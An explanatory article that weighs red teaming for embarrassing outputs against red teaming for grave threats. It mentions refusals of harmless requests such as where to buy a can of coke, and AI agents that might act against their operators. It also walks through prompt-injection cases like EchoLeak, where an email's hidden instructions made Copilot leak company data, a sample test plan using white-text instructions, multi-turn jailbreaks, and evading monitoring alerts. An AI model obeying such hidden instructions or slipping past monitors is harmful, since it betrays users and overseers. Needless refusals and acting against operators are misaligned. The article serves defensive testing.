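# AI red teaming: whether to test for publicly embarrassing harms or for the gravest threats

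## What red teaming is and what the dispute is about

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by attacking or provoking it, as an adversary or a difficult user would, so that developers learn of failures before someone exploits or stumbles on them. AI companies test their models this way before release, outside researchers test products already in use, and governments have written red teaming into their AI policies. No team can test everything, and people in the field disagree about what to test first. Critics say much of the work prevents outputs that would embarrass a company and neglects the failures that would do the most damage.

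Suppose a red team has spent a week testing an office chatbot that answers employees' questions and can read their email and documents. One tester coaxed the chatbot into writing a racial slur. Another sent an employee an email containing a hidden instruction, and when the chatbot read the mailbox, it followed the instruction and sent company files to the tester. The team has one more week and must decide which finding deserves it.

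Both findings have counterparts outside the example. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field from Carnegie Mellon University, points to well-publicized cases of AI systems producing text hostile to marginalized groups, and says these cases made worries about the technology credible. The leak worked much like EchoLeak, a flaw that the security firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an email that Copilot would retrieve along with other company content. Copilot would then follow the instructions in the email and encode internal data into a web request that the outsider could observe, without the victim clicking anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database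 scored it at 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no attacks on customers.

The offensive outputs reached the public, while EchoLeak, as far as Microsoft knows, harmed nobody. But similar flaws keep turning up. In June, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported one that exposed company files and login codes, and in December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, together called ReLeak. Criminals also use hidden instructions. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that contain a lure for the human reader and a hidden instruction for the reader's AI assistant, though it did not say how widespread the campaign was (*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Infosecurity Magazine).

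### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" comes from the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colors to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a think tank that ran military simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. The red side's job was to think like the enemy and find weaknesses in the plan. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computing, with teams that simulated attacks on classified systems. The US standards agency NIST still defines a red team in a similar way, which WTOP (2026) summarizes as a group authorized to simulate attacks on an organization's systems.

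AI red teaming started close to this tradition. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. The team mostly looked for ordinary security holes and for inputs that evade older machine-learning models, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Chatbots changed the work because anyone can attack one by typing messages to it.

A safeguard is anything a developer puts in place to stop a harmful use or behavior, such as filters, monitoring, account bans, or training the model to decline harmful requests. A refusal is a response in which the model declines what a user asks. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

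OpenAI says in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) that it has brought in outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. By August 2023, when thousands of people signed up to provoke eight language models at the hacker conference DEF CON, many people took "red teaming" to mean getting a chatbot to say something forbidden. That autumn, Jessica Ji of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, asked what the term still meant. Ji wrote that typing prompts is an accessible and attention-grabbing way to probe a model, but that it resembles stress testing more than breaking into a network. Prompting also leaves out attacks such as stealing the model or the data it can access.

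The term "red teaming" now covers both kinds of work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reproduces two instruction sheets from that year. KAIST, a South Korean university, asks participants to collect prejudiced answers about *jibangdae*, Korea's provincial universities, and tells them to "Make AI say something harmful". Gray Swan, an AI security company, tells testers to work "in a pentest or bug bounty style", like professionals a company pays to break into its systems. Testers would be unlikely to find the email leak by following the KAIST sheet and would have little reason to collect stereotypes under Gray Swan's.

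Sven Cattell, who organized the DEF CON event, tried to sort this out in a 2024 keynote at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, *"Secure AI" is 20 years old*. Cattell said that some of the new red teamers do brand safety, which means protecting a company's reputation by making it harder for its models to say bad things, while others assess safety, for instance by testing for bias. Cattell counts neither as red teaming proper, because neither involves an adversary, and said the DEF CON event was misnamed too. Under these categories, the slur would be a brand safety finding and the email leak a red teaming one.

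Many people use "red teaming" more broadly. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming in workplaces, counts security testing, content moderation and audits for discrimination. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which Feffer and colleagues quote, also listed discriminatory outputs among the flaws to look for. Cattell's sorting is still useful, but it depends on whether someone is attacking, not on how much harm follows. A model can do damage without being attacked. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models gave speakers of African-American English lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of standard American English.

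Richard Harang of the chipmaker NVIDIA described a different gap in a 2024 abstract, reprinted in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*. Harang wrote that most security research covers either social harms or the language model alone, and that the application around the model gets less attention. The email leak is an example of that gap. The model, the mailbox and the web connection each work normally, and the failure appears only when a tester runs them together. Testing the whole product in this way is called system-level testing.

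### What a threat model contains

To compare the slur with the leak, a team needs a threat model for each output, which is a stated account of who might cause harm, to what, by which route and with what resources. Threat modeling means writing these accounts and ranking them so that the team tests the most important threats first. In a later guide to red-teaming tools, CSET uses the example of a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried that a smooth talker will persuade an employee to open the vault gives the team personnel files. If the team gets the wrong tools, it may fail to open the vault, and the bank may think it is safer than it is.

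Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft break a threat model into five parts: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques the actor uses, the weakness that makes them work, and the impact. In their example, the system is an assistant that summarizes email, the actor is a scammer, and the technique is a hidden instruction to output a malicious link. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their developer's instructions from the text they are processing. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data.

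The office leak fits this scheme easily. Its actor is an outsider who needs only an email address, and its impact is the loss of company files. The slur's impact depends largely on who the actor is. If an employee jailbreaks the chatbot, the only reader at first is the person who asked for the slur, and most of the damage comes later, if a screenshot circulates. If the chatbot writes the slur unprompted in a reply to a colleague, there is no attacker, and the colleague sees an insult from the employer's own software. Microsoft's scheme covers both cases because its actor can be an ordinary user who means no harm.

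Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start from a potential impact and work backward to the ways it could happen. They add that the impact depends heavily on how a company uses the model, and that the same model poses far more risk when it summarizes patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

Many AI red teams seem to skip threat modeling. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) summarizes a comparison of AI red teaming with the older practice of red teaming in cybersecurity. The comparison found that most AI efforts concentrate on prompt-based jailbreaks and do little threat modeling.

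### The charge of theater

Critics call this kind of testing "security theater," a phrase that TechTarget's *What is security theater?* credits to the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. It means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. One of Schneier's examples is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports after the September 11 attacks with no bullets in their guns. In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), Schneier argued that such measures also use up resources that could do more good elsewhere, while the measures that work are largely invisible. Applied to AI, the complaint is that a company can show the public a chatbot that refuses to swear, but has nothing comparable to show after closing a data leak that nobody had heard of.

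GreaterWrong's *Censorship* index lists a September 2022 post, by a writer using the name Yitz, whose title calls public-facing censorship "safety theater". "Pretend safety" is a blunter label for the same complaint. To support either accusation, a critic has to show that a measure reassures people and that it protects them little. Showing that it protects them little takes evidence about harm, which an offensive screenshot cannot supply. Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, defended some security theater. He approved of hospital bracelets that guard newborns against abduction, a very rare crime, because they calm parents who feel less safe than they are.

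Feffer and colleagues' academic version of the charge is narrower than the slogan. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but argue that offering it as the answer to every worry about a model "verges on security theater". They also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk each tested. Sixty-nine dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that everyone would call unacceptable, such as leaks of private information. They conclude that disputed risks get undue effort. The count only partly supports the critics, because the disputed group includes requests for bomb-making instructions, which few people would call merely embarrassing. The count also covers only published research, and companies do not publish all of their testing.

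### Visibility and severity

An embarrassing harm is a failure that would draw bad publicity for the developer, whether or not it does much damage. A grave threat is a route to severe damage, such as help with a major cyberattack or a biological weapon, or an AI agent that acts against its operators. A failure can be both embarrassing and grave, or neither, and part of the confusion comes from treating the two as opposites.

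| | Milder damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|
| The public readily sees it | A user coaxes an office chatbot into writing a slur and posts a screenshot | An image editor makes fake intimate pictures of a real person |
| The public seldom sees it | A chatbot declines to say where to buy a can of coke | A hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant leak company files |

The image editor example comes from the CSET guide, which describes the mental and social harm to the people in the pictures. Such a failure would both embarrass the company and hurt someone. The can of coke example comes from *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test questions for catching models whose safety training makes them refuse too much. The office leak is severe for one company, but far less serious than a biological weapon.

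People will disagree about what belongs in each cell, and someone a chatbot has insulted may not accept the label "milder". The grid also leaves out how often each failure happens. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a small harm that happens thousands of times a day can outweigh a large one that may never happen. Much of the argument over priorities is about those probabilities.

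Ranking harms matters mainly because testers are limited. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept probing the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Two other exercises ran for six or seven months. Testers in short sessions may not try attacks that take longer to build. Expertise is also scarce, and a tester who is good at spotting bias in a dialect may be no help with a data leak. But budgets can be shifted from one kind of harm to another, and so can the attention of the managers who decide what to fix.

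One camp holds that testers should spend them first on the worst damage that realistic adversaries could do, and leave offensive outputs for later. Another replies that the failures the public sees often do real harm to real people, while lists of grave threats can be speculative or can serve the interests of the companies that write them. A third camp holds that neither kind of test can show a model to be safe, because a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean that the risk is low, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns.

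## The case for starting from realistic adversaries and grave threats

The argument for starting from realistic adversaries comes from computer security, where people first debated it in relation to spam filters and phishing detectors. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) criticized academics who study attacks on machine-learning models for preparing for opponents who rarely appear in practice. Four of its six authors worked in industry, at Meta, the antivirus maker Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence.

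### Attackers take the easy way in

A gradient here measures how a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. An attacker who can compute it can alter a picture's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, yet cause the model to misclassify the picture. Many of the thousands of published papers on attacks against machine learning use this method.

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for criminals who do the same and found no clear case. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They also studied data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages by their appearance. In July 2022, the software could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through about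 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool it. The phishers had restyled the impersonated company's name, blurred or cropped its logo, or left the logo out. Such tricks are decades old and can be done without computing gradients.

The sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss any page that fooled the detector completely. It is also impossible to tell for certain from a finished page how its maker designed it. On a conference poster the following year, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, a later study of 451,000 phishing sites, also found phishers using simple tricks such as removing logos, but it found others attacking the detection models directly. Simple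 methods are therefore common, but they are not the only ones in use.

The 2022 paper also shows that academic attacks target only a small part of a real defense. Facebook's spam defenses first check whether a program is posting, then whether the account is fake or stolen, and then whether it behaves like a spammer's account. Only posts that pass all three checks reach the models that judge content, the usual target of academic attacks. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only 20% ran experiments on real systems, and 27% never mentioned cost.

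Papers that do mention cost may measure the wrong thing. Researchers often count an attack's cost in queries, the number of times the attacker tries something on the target. In a 2021 contest, teams had to disguise ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. The winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but it had two people and finished on day 42. The third-place contestant worked alone, used 608 queries, and finished in 12 days. A criminal who has to pay for labor would presumably prefer the third-place method.

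Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argued on economic grounds that defenders cannot protect two billion internet users from every possible attack, as security engineers traditionally assumed they had to. Herley also considered this unnecessary, because criminals who want money need attacks that are profitable on average and work on many targets. Many technically possible attacks don't meet both conditions. Herley still thought the traditional rule suitable for high-assurance settings, where a breach is intolerable. That exception matters for AI because some of the threats that worry people most come from attackers who are not seeking profit.

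### Borrowing from cybersecurity

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, applied the argument to chatbots and AI agents. Three of them had also worked on the Carnegie Mellon survey that used the phrase "security theater". They want AI red teaming to become a specialty within the older field of cyber red teaming. They argue that an attacker will exploit whichever weakness is easier to use, whether it lies in the model or in the software around it, so a team that tests only one of the two is not imitating an attacker.

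The evidence comes from a comparison of 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming, based on the stages of work that each paper mentions. A cyber red team begins with a pre-engagement stage, when it agrees with its client on the scope, the attackers to imitate and the rules. It then scans the system and analyzes its weaknesses before exploiting them. None of the 99 AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, scanning, vulnerability analysis or an attack on the system's non-AI software. All of them reported an attack on an AI component, which none of the 69 cyber papers did.

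Published papers don't record everything a team did. Researchers have little reason to write up a scoping meeting, and company teams may do a lot of work they never publish. Still, it would be odd for 99 papers to leave out the same stages if AI red teams routinely went through them. Cyber teams could miss things too. In the office example, an AI team might get the assistant to produce the slur but never check how it connects to the mail server, while a cyber team might examine the server closely but never think of writing the model a letter.

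Sinha and colleagues list three common failures in how AI red teams handle threat models: looking only at the model, ignoring easier ways for an attacker to reach the same end, and speculating about threats without checking what real attackers do. They particularly criticize jailbreak research, in which someone may work for weeks to make a chatbot explain how to pick a lock when a web search would bring up a video. The useful measure is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Jailbreak researchers also tend to compete over small gains in success rate without describing the attacker or paying much attention to what would follow from a success.

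They make three recommendations:

- Write down an explicit threat model, as specific as possible, and keep to it during testing.
- Build profiles of likely attackers from threat intelligence (reports on what attackers have recently done) and from the system's own usage records, and update the profiles often.
- Go after the vulnerabilities with the highest risk, weighing the damage against the likelihood that someone will exploit them.

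This approach covers more than hackers and stolen files. Sinha and colleagues tell teams to bring in psychologists or sociologists when psychological harm is within scope, and chemists or virologists when weapons are. They don't single out catastrophes, and they note that some critics think the field already worries too much about future risks. Whether a threat is realistic is a separate question from whether it is grave.

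Sinha and colleagues also expect AI teams to benefit from cybersecurity's disclosure practices. Researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told the company, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw, which Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented.

### Judging a product by what it is for

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) go further than Sinha and colleagues by naming what should get lower priority. They argue that testing against a product's safety specification, under a realistic threat model, should take priority over testing for "abstract social biases or ethical principles". The team works at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers.

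Wang and colleagues think each product needs its own safety specification, a statement of what it should and should not do, because the same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. A model that helps novelists brainstorm may need to write about crime and sex, while one that teaches mathematics to children may not. Public libraries hold plenty of material that chatbots refuse to produce. A tester who asks whether a model is "harmful" in general has no clear way to tell when an attack has succeeded.

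They distinguish a model (the trained network) from a product (an application built on it) and a system (the product together with its monitoring, staff, users and surroundings). They want red teams to test the system. Majumdar and colleagues reached a similar view the same year, and proposed that teams examine the whole development lifecycle as well as the model.

To judge whether a threat model is realistic, Wang and colleagues would have testers ask:

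- Is the adversary the user, or an outsider who can reach the model through something it reads?
- What does the adversary want the model to do, and what would they gain from it?
- How many adversaries are there, and how much computing power do they have?
- Do they know which model they are dealing with, or could they find out?
- Can they see inside the model, or only send it inputs and read its outputs?
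- Can they keep probing it until something works?

These questions rule out much published work. Many studies allow an attacker unlimited attempts on a commercial chatbot, but a company that saw thousands of suspicious requests from one account could ban the user or patch the weakness. Other studies give the attacker a full copy of the model but have them search for clever prompts. Someone with a full copy could instead retrain it slightly, which is usually enough to break its safeguards.

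Wang and colleagues also think chatbot testers should spend more effort on multi-turn attacks, which unfold over a conversation, than on single-message attacks. Models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to multi-turn ones. Input and output filters also catch single-message attacks more easily, and the harder ones seem to be isolated glitches that developers can patch quickly. A conversation gives a user more chances to wear down the safeguards. Some chatbots also remember earlier conversations, which may create weaknesses that a single-message test would never reveal.

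This advice is for chatbots whose user is the attacker. EchoLeak needed only one email from an outsider and no conversation. Wang and colleagues treat agents separately for this reason, and say that attacks on an agent may arrive through images, sensors, code or tool output. A team that applied "multi-turn first" to every product would repeat the mistake they warn against.

Their case for testing whole systems is that most misuse takes many requests, so a company can let some bad answers through, notice the pattern and ban the person responsible before much harm follows. Refusals have to work every time only if a single answer could cause a catastrophe. Red teams should therefore attack the monitoring too, by trying to complete a harmful task without setting off an alert.

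The argument is weaker on bias. The quality of a specification depends on the company that writes it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may profit from a product that is addictive and bad for some of its users. They ask testers to look for harms that the specification omits, which helps, but testers then need some idea of harm that did not come from the company. Whether a bias is "abstract" also depends on the product. Prejudice against a dialect may seem abstract in a general chatbot, but in software that screens job applicants it affects who gets an interview.

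### A threat model for an office assistant

CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* describes a threat model, drawn from a real exercise, for an assistant that can read, write and send email and see private company data. Suppose a company with a few hundred employees is about to install such an assistant, and its red team has two weeks to test it.

The team begins with the assets worth protecting. These include customer records, contracts, pay data, login codes and the well-being of the people who read the assistant's output. The ability to send email in an employee's name is also an asset, and a fraudster might value it more than any file.

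It then lists the actors. A criminal outside the company wants money and needs only an employee's address. A curious employee wants to see what colleagues earn, and a bored one wants to make the assistant say something outrageous. A busy employee means no harm but gives vague instructions.

Entry points are the places where an actor's words can reach the model. Employees' words reach it through the chat box, and outsiders' through incoming email, attachments, calendar invitations and any web page the assistant opens. A team that thinks of the product as a chatbot could easily test only the chat box.

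A route to harm links an actor to an asset through an entry point. To rank the routes, the team can follow a procedure recommended by Apruzzese and colleagues. The team first makes a rough estimate of an attack's likelihood by weighing what the attacker would gain against what they would spend or lose. It then combines that likelihood with the damage to get the risk. The criminal can send an email for almost nothing, reuse the text against other companies, and sell the stolen files or hold them for ransom. The bored employee would get only amusement from an attack and might be fired for it.

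The figures in this table are invented, to show the method. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Route to harm | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal's email contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant sends out company files | 10% | $3,000,000 | $300,000 |
| A criminal's email makes the assistant send customers false bank details | 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 |
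| An employee asks for pay data and gets it | 30% | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| An employee asks the assistant to tidy a mailbox, and it deletes records the company needs | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| An employee coaxes out a slur and posts a screenshot | 20% | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| The assistant insults a customer without any prompting | 5% | $50,000 | $2,500 |

Each row suggests a test. For the first, the team fills a test mailbox with traceable fake files, then emails it from an outside account, with instructions hidden in white text, attachments and calendar invitations. The attack succeeds if a traceable file leaves the company by any path, including a web link that the assistant builds. Testers should also record whether anyone in the company noticed. For the pay data, a tester logs in as a junior employee and politely asks for it. The test for the mailbox row is a series of ordinary, slightly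 careless requests, with no attack involved.

CSET warns against using one red-teaming test as a substitute for another. A tool for tricking an assistant into emailing secrets does not measure how likely that assistant is to destroy a company's systems on its own, because the two cases involve different people and different kinds of harm.

"Make it say something offensive" ranks fifth out of six. The red team might spend an afternoon on it, or run a ready-made list of prompts overnight. A low-ranked threat can still be worth defending against, because Apruzzese and colleagues' last step is to compare the risk with the cost of a defense. Asking employees to approve every outgoing email with a company file attached might cost $60,000 a year in lost time, and would be worth it if it prevented most of a $300,000 loss. A slur filter that cost a few hundred dollars would also be worth having.

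Now suppose the same model powers a mathematics tutor for 200,000 children. The tutor has no mailbox and no company files, so the top two rows no longer apply. Some children will type rude words to see what happens, and others will get an offensive reply without trying. Many are too young to shrug it off. Offensive output therefore moves to or near the top of the list, along with replies to a child who mentions self-harm. Testers also now have to write the kinds of messages a bored ten-year-old would send.

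The ranking also depends on whose losses the team counts. The office loses little from a screenshot, but the vendor that sold it the assistant has thousands of other customers and might lose a great deal. Cyber red teaming has traditionally focused on harm to organizations, and Sinha and colleagues include harm to reputation. A vendor could therefore follow the whole procedure honestly and still put the slur first. Threat modeling requires a team to state what it is protecting, and it will move embarrassing outputs down the list only if the team is not mainly protecting the developer's reputation.

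### Where the likelihoods come from

One objection to the table is that its numbers are made up. A real team would have to make up some of its numbers too, and critics of this approach say that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack that has never happened.

The complaint is not too serious for ordinary crime, because a team can estimate what a new attack would cost and earn before anyone tries it. Hiding instructions in emails would have looked profitable to criminals well before the first reported case. Sinha and colleagues want teams to update their attacker profiles often because these estimates go out of date, especially as AI tools make attacks cheaper. They also leave room for speculative threat models, particularly in research, as long as the team works out the whole attack path and keeps it realistic.

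A red team's results depend on assumptions about likelihood even if the team declines to estimate it. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got past the safeguards. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats this rate as an estimate that has to be defined against a probabilistic threat model, a description of what attacks to expect and how often. A team that averages its results over 100 prompts treats each prompt as equally important, even if it doesn't mean to. Wang and colleagues give the example of a red team that tries one successful jailbreak, stops, and reports an attack success rate of 100%. If it also tries 99 that don't work, it will report 1% for the same model. They add that one set of bioweapon instructions may matter more than a hundred minor violations.

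The complaint has more force against the gravest threats. If an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a given year because of a particular model, the expected loss is $1 million a year, more than three times the top row of the table. If the chance is one in a hundred million, the expected loss is $10,000, and the attack ranks below the untidy mailbox. Nobody has data that could show which probability is closer to the truth. Comparing an attacker's costs with the payoff doesn't help much either, because Herley's argument applies to criminals who need to make money, and a terrorist group or a government at war isn't looking for a return on investment.

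Red teams can specify the attacker without estimating how likely an attack is. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems, proposes red-teaming requirements for named classes of adversary, from OC3 (persistent attackers without state backing) to OC5 (states with very large resources). Each class would have its own red team, budget and permissions. A team playing an OC5 attacker might get an insider's login, physical access to the building, full knowledge of the system and the kind of network access an attacker would gain from an unknown software flaw. The exercise would test whether an attacker with those means can get in, but not how likely one is to try, so someone would still have to decide which class a company must be ready for.

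The camp's case is therefore stronger on realistic adversaries than on grave threats. A team can rank the ways an attacker could reach an office assistant well enough to know that testing attacks sent by email deserves more time than testing for slurs. But to rank a biological attack first, it has to rely mostly on how much damage the attack would do and on expert judgment of how likely it is.

### Whether AI is too different

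Others object that AI is different in kind from ordinary software and doesn't belong under cybersecurity. Sinha and colleagues cite an article from an industry body for this view, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming*, which describes generative AI as more dynamic and less predictable than other software. It quotes a panelist, Gavin Klondike, who calls AI red teaming "more holistic" because it covers safety and ethics as well as security. People who hold this view have proposed separate centers for reporting AI flaws and separate rewards for finding them. They fear that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

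Sinha and colleagues grant many of the differences between AI models and ordinary software. AI models fail in ways nobody predicted, often for reasons that are hard to find. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary software bug with a small change to the code, while many AI weaknesses have no known fix. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to stop tiny changes to images from fooling image classifiers, with little progress.

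But cybersecurity has dealt with unfixable flaws before. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic across the internet is insecure but too widespread to replace. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out and add further layers of defense. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They also argue that AI vulnerabilities are not different in kind from software ones, even if the systems are, since an attacker will combine the two whenever that is the easiest way in. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, similarly says that AI systems are a type of software and that their testing belongs within established software testing.

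The reply is convincing where there is an attacker, as in the email leak, but less so for an AI agent that acts against its operators, because the software is then the adversary. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from existing cybersecurity threat models, and suggest borrowing from how companies guard against disloyal employees. In 2025 they thought such agents posed very little risk so far but might pose more as they became more capable. A team following their advice would have to keep reassessing that risk.

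Starting from a realistic adversary helps least where nobody is attacking the system. CSET's other example is a chatbot that gives false legal information to people with no legal training, who may act on it and be fined. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that testers tend to picture someone trying to break the system because red teaming inherited its idea of a threat from its adversarial past. A threat model can include someone who asks for legal advice in good faith, but a team that begins by asking who would attack the chatbot may never think of that person.

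## The case for testing the harms the public sees

Supporters of testing for visible failures point to the people those failures can harm, such as someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice in good faith. They also argue that if a company can't stop its chatbot from praising racism, it may be unable to stop a more powerful system from doing something worse. This second argument appeals to people who worry about human extinction.

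### Who gets hurt

A failure that embarrasses a company may harm someone else much more. A chatbot's callous reply to a suicidal user, for example, would make headlines, but the worse harm would be to the user. In conversations with a chatbot, Microsoft's red team has played a range of distressed users, including one who had lost a loved one and one who intended self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues list the possible impact as damage to the user's mental health. When they wrote, the team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines to help testers tell an acceptable reply from a risky one.

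Conversations with vulnerable users are common. In its memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, MIRI, a research institute that warns that AI could destroy humanity, cites Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), who analyzed millions of AI conversations. They estimated that about 76,000 conversations a day have a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality, and that 300,000 a day involve a severely vulnerable user. These are estimates of risky conversations, not injured people, but they suggest that many users are at risk without attacking the AI.

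In 2023, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, listed other present harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their list includes deepfake pornography, defamation, wrongful arrests, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care.

Whether an output seems merely embarrassing also depends on who is judging it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares AI red teams with the early content moderators of social media. The platforms first asked their own engineers and other employees to decide what to remove, and the usual rule was "Feel bad? Take it down". These employees were not much like the platforms' users around the world, and platforms that relied on them often underestimated the harm to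 women, racial and ethnic minorities, and people with stigmatized sexual and gender identities.

Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research see AI companies starting in the same way. The companies readily say that their models will produce harmful content, but they rarely explain how they decide what is harmful. OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the departments that police online platforms. An engineer who isn't the target of a slur can easily treat it as just bad publicity.

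The best answer to this argument is that the injuries are real, but embarrassment is not a good way to find them. Gillespie and colleagues themselves say that user complaints and critical press coverage have fueled AI red teaming. A team that follows the press will test what journalists like to try. It may never look at a tenant-screening tool that rejects people from one neighborhood, because the rejected applicants have nothing to screenshot and post. A team that cares about injuries should therefore rank failures by how badly they hurt people, whether or not anyone would write about them. Threat modelers such as Sinha and colleagues could accept that, since their method already allows for psychological harm.

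People also disagree about what counts as harm. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), drew on 26 interviews and their own observations at three public red-teaming events. One practitioner told them that the uncertainty begins with what people want from a model. Their example is Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. Google had been trying to fix another visible failure, image generators' tendency to draw every chief executive as a white man, and its system added hidden words about diversity to users' prompts. Some people thought that a model should not repeat historical bias, while others called the correction "woke" or ahistorical. A red team could easily have found the images of the soldiers without resolving this disagreement about what the model should produce.

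Testing for offensive material can also harm the testers. They may have to think like a harasser or a sex trafficker to write prompts, then read the replies. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress that comes from acting against one's own ethical code. They found little research on red teamers, but content moderators who do similar work have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Companies also pass some of the work to people with little protection. Anthropic's researchers once hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly", and other companies use contractors overseas. Gillespie and colleagues want better support for these workers, not less testing. Still, a manager who orders more hate-speech testing should consider the harm to the testers.

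### Ordinary users in the threat model

One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." Another, from cybersecurity, said that security people get annoyed when others bring fairness, ethics or accountability into the field, and call such work "not really red-teaming". Microsoft's experience suggests that both problems are manageable. By October 2024 its red team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products, using the same five-part threat model for security flaws and for harms to ordinary users.

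The table sets out two of the cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe.

| Part of the threat model | A biased image generator | A flaw in a video application |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model that makes pictures from text | An application that processes video with generative AI |
| Actor | An average user | An attacker |
| Technique | Ask for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender | Scan the services the application uses, upload a malicious video file, and watch the replies for details of internal resources |
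| Weakness | Bias in the model | An outdated copy of FFmpeg, a video-processing program, which lets an outsider make the company's server send requests for them |
| Impact | Pictures that may reinforce gender stereotypes | Access to internal resources and greater privileges |

The second case is a conventional security flaw called server-side request forgery, and the attacker didn't need to fool the model. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The first case involves no attacker and no software malfunction in the usual sense, but the same five headings describe it easily.

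Bullwinkel and colleagues also think it is probably worse for a model to produce harmful content for an ordinary user by accident than for an attacker who tricks it into doing so. Most AI safety research nevertheless assumes an attacker. By their standard, an office chatbot that insults an employee unprompted deserves more attention than one that writes a slur after an hour of coaxing.

Many AI products can't do anything catastrophic, which makes it more important to test for harm to ordinary users. A small model is likely to have only rudimentary knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, so Bullwinkel and colleagues say red teams may be able to skip that risk. If such a model also has no access to email or files, harm to its users may be most of what is left to test.

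These harms are difficult to rank. Microsoft's team found them pervasive but hard to measure, for three reasons. A model's answers vary, so testers can't tell from one bad reply how often it will happen. Testers also can't see why the model gave the reply, so they don't know which other prompts would have the same effect. And they need a detailed policy on what counts as harm, because people's judgments differ. With most conventional security flaws, a tester can repeat the attack, explain it and judge its severity fairly easily.

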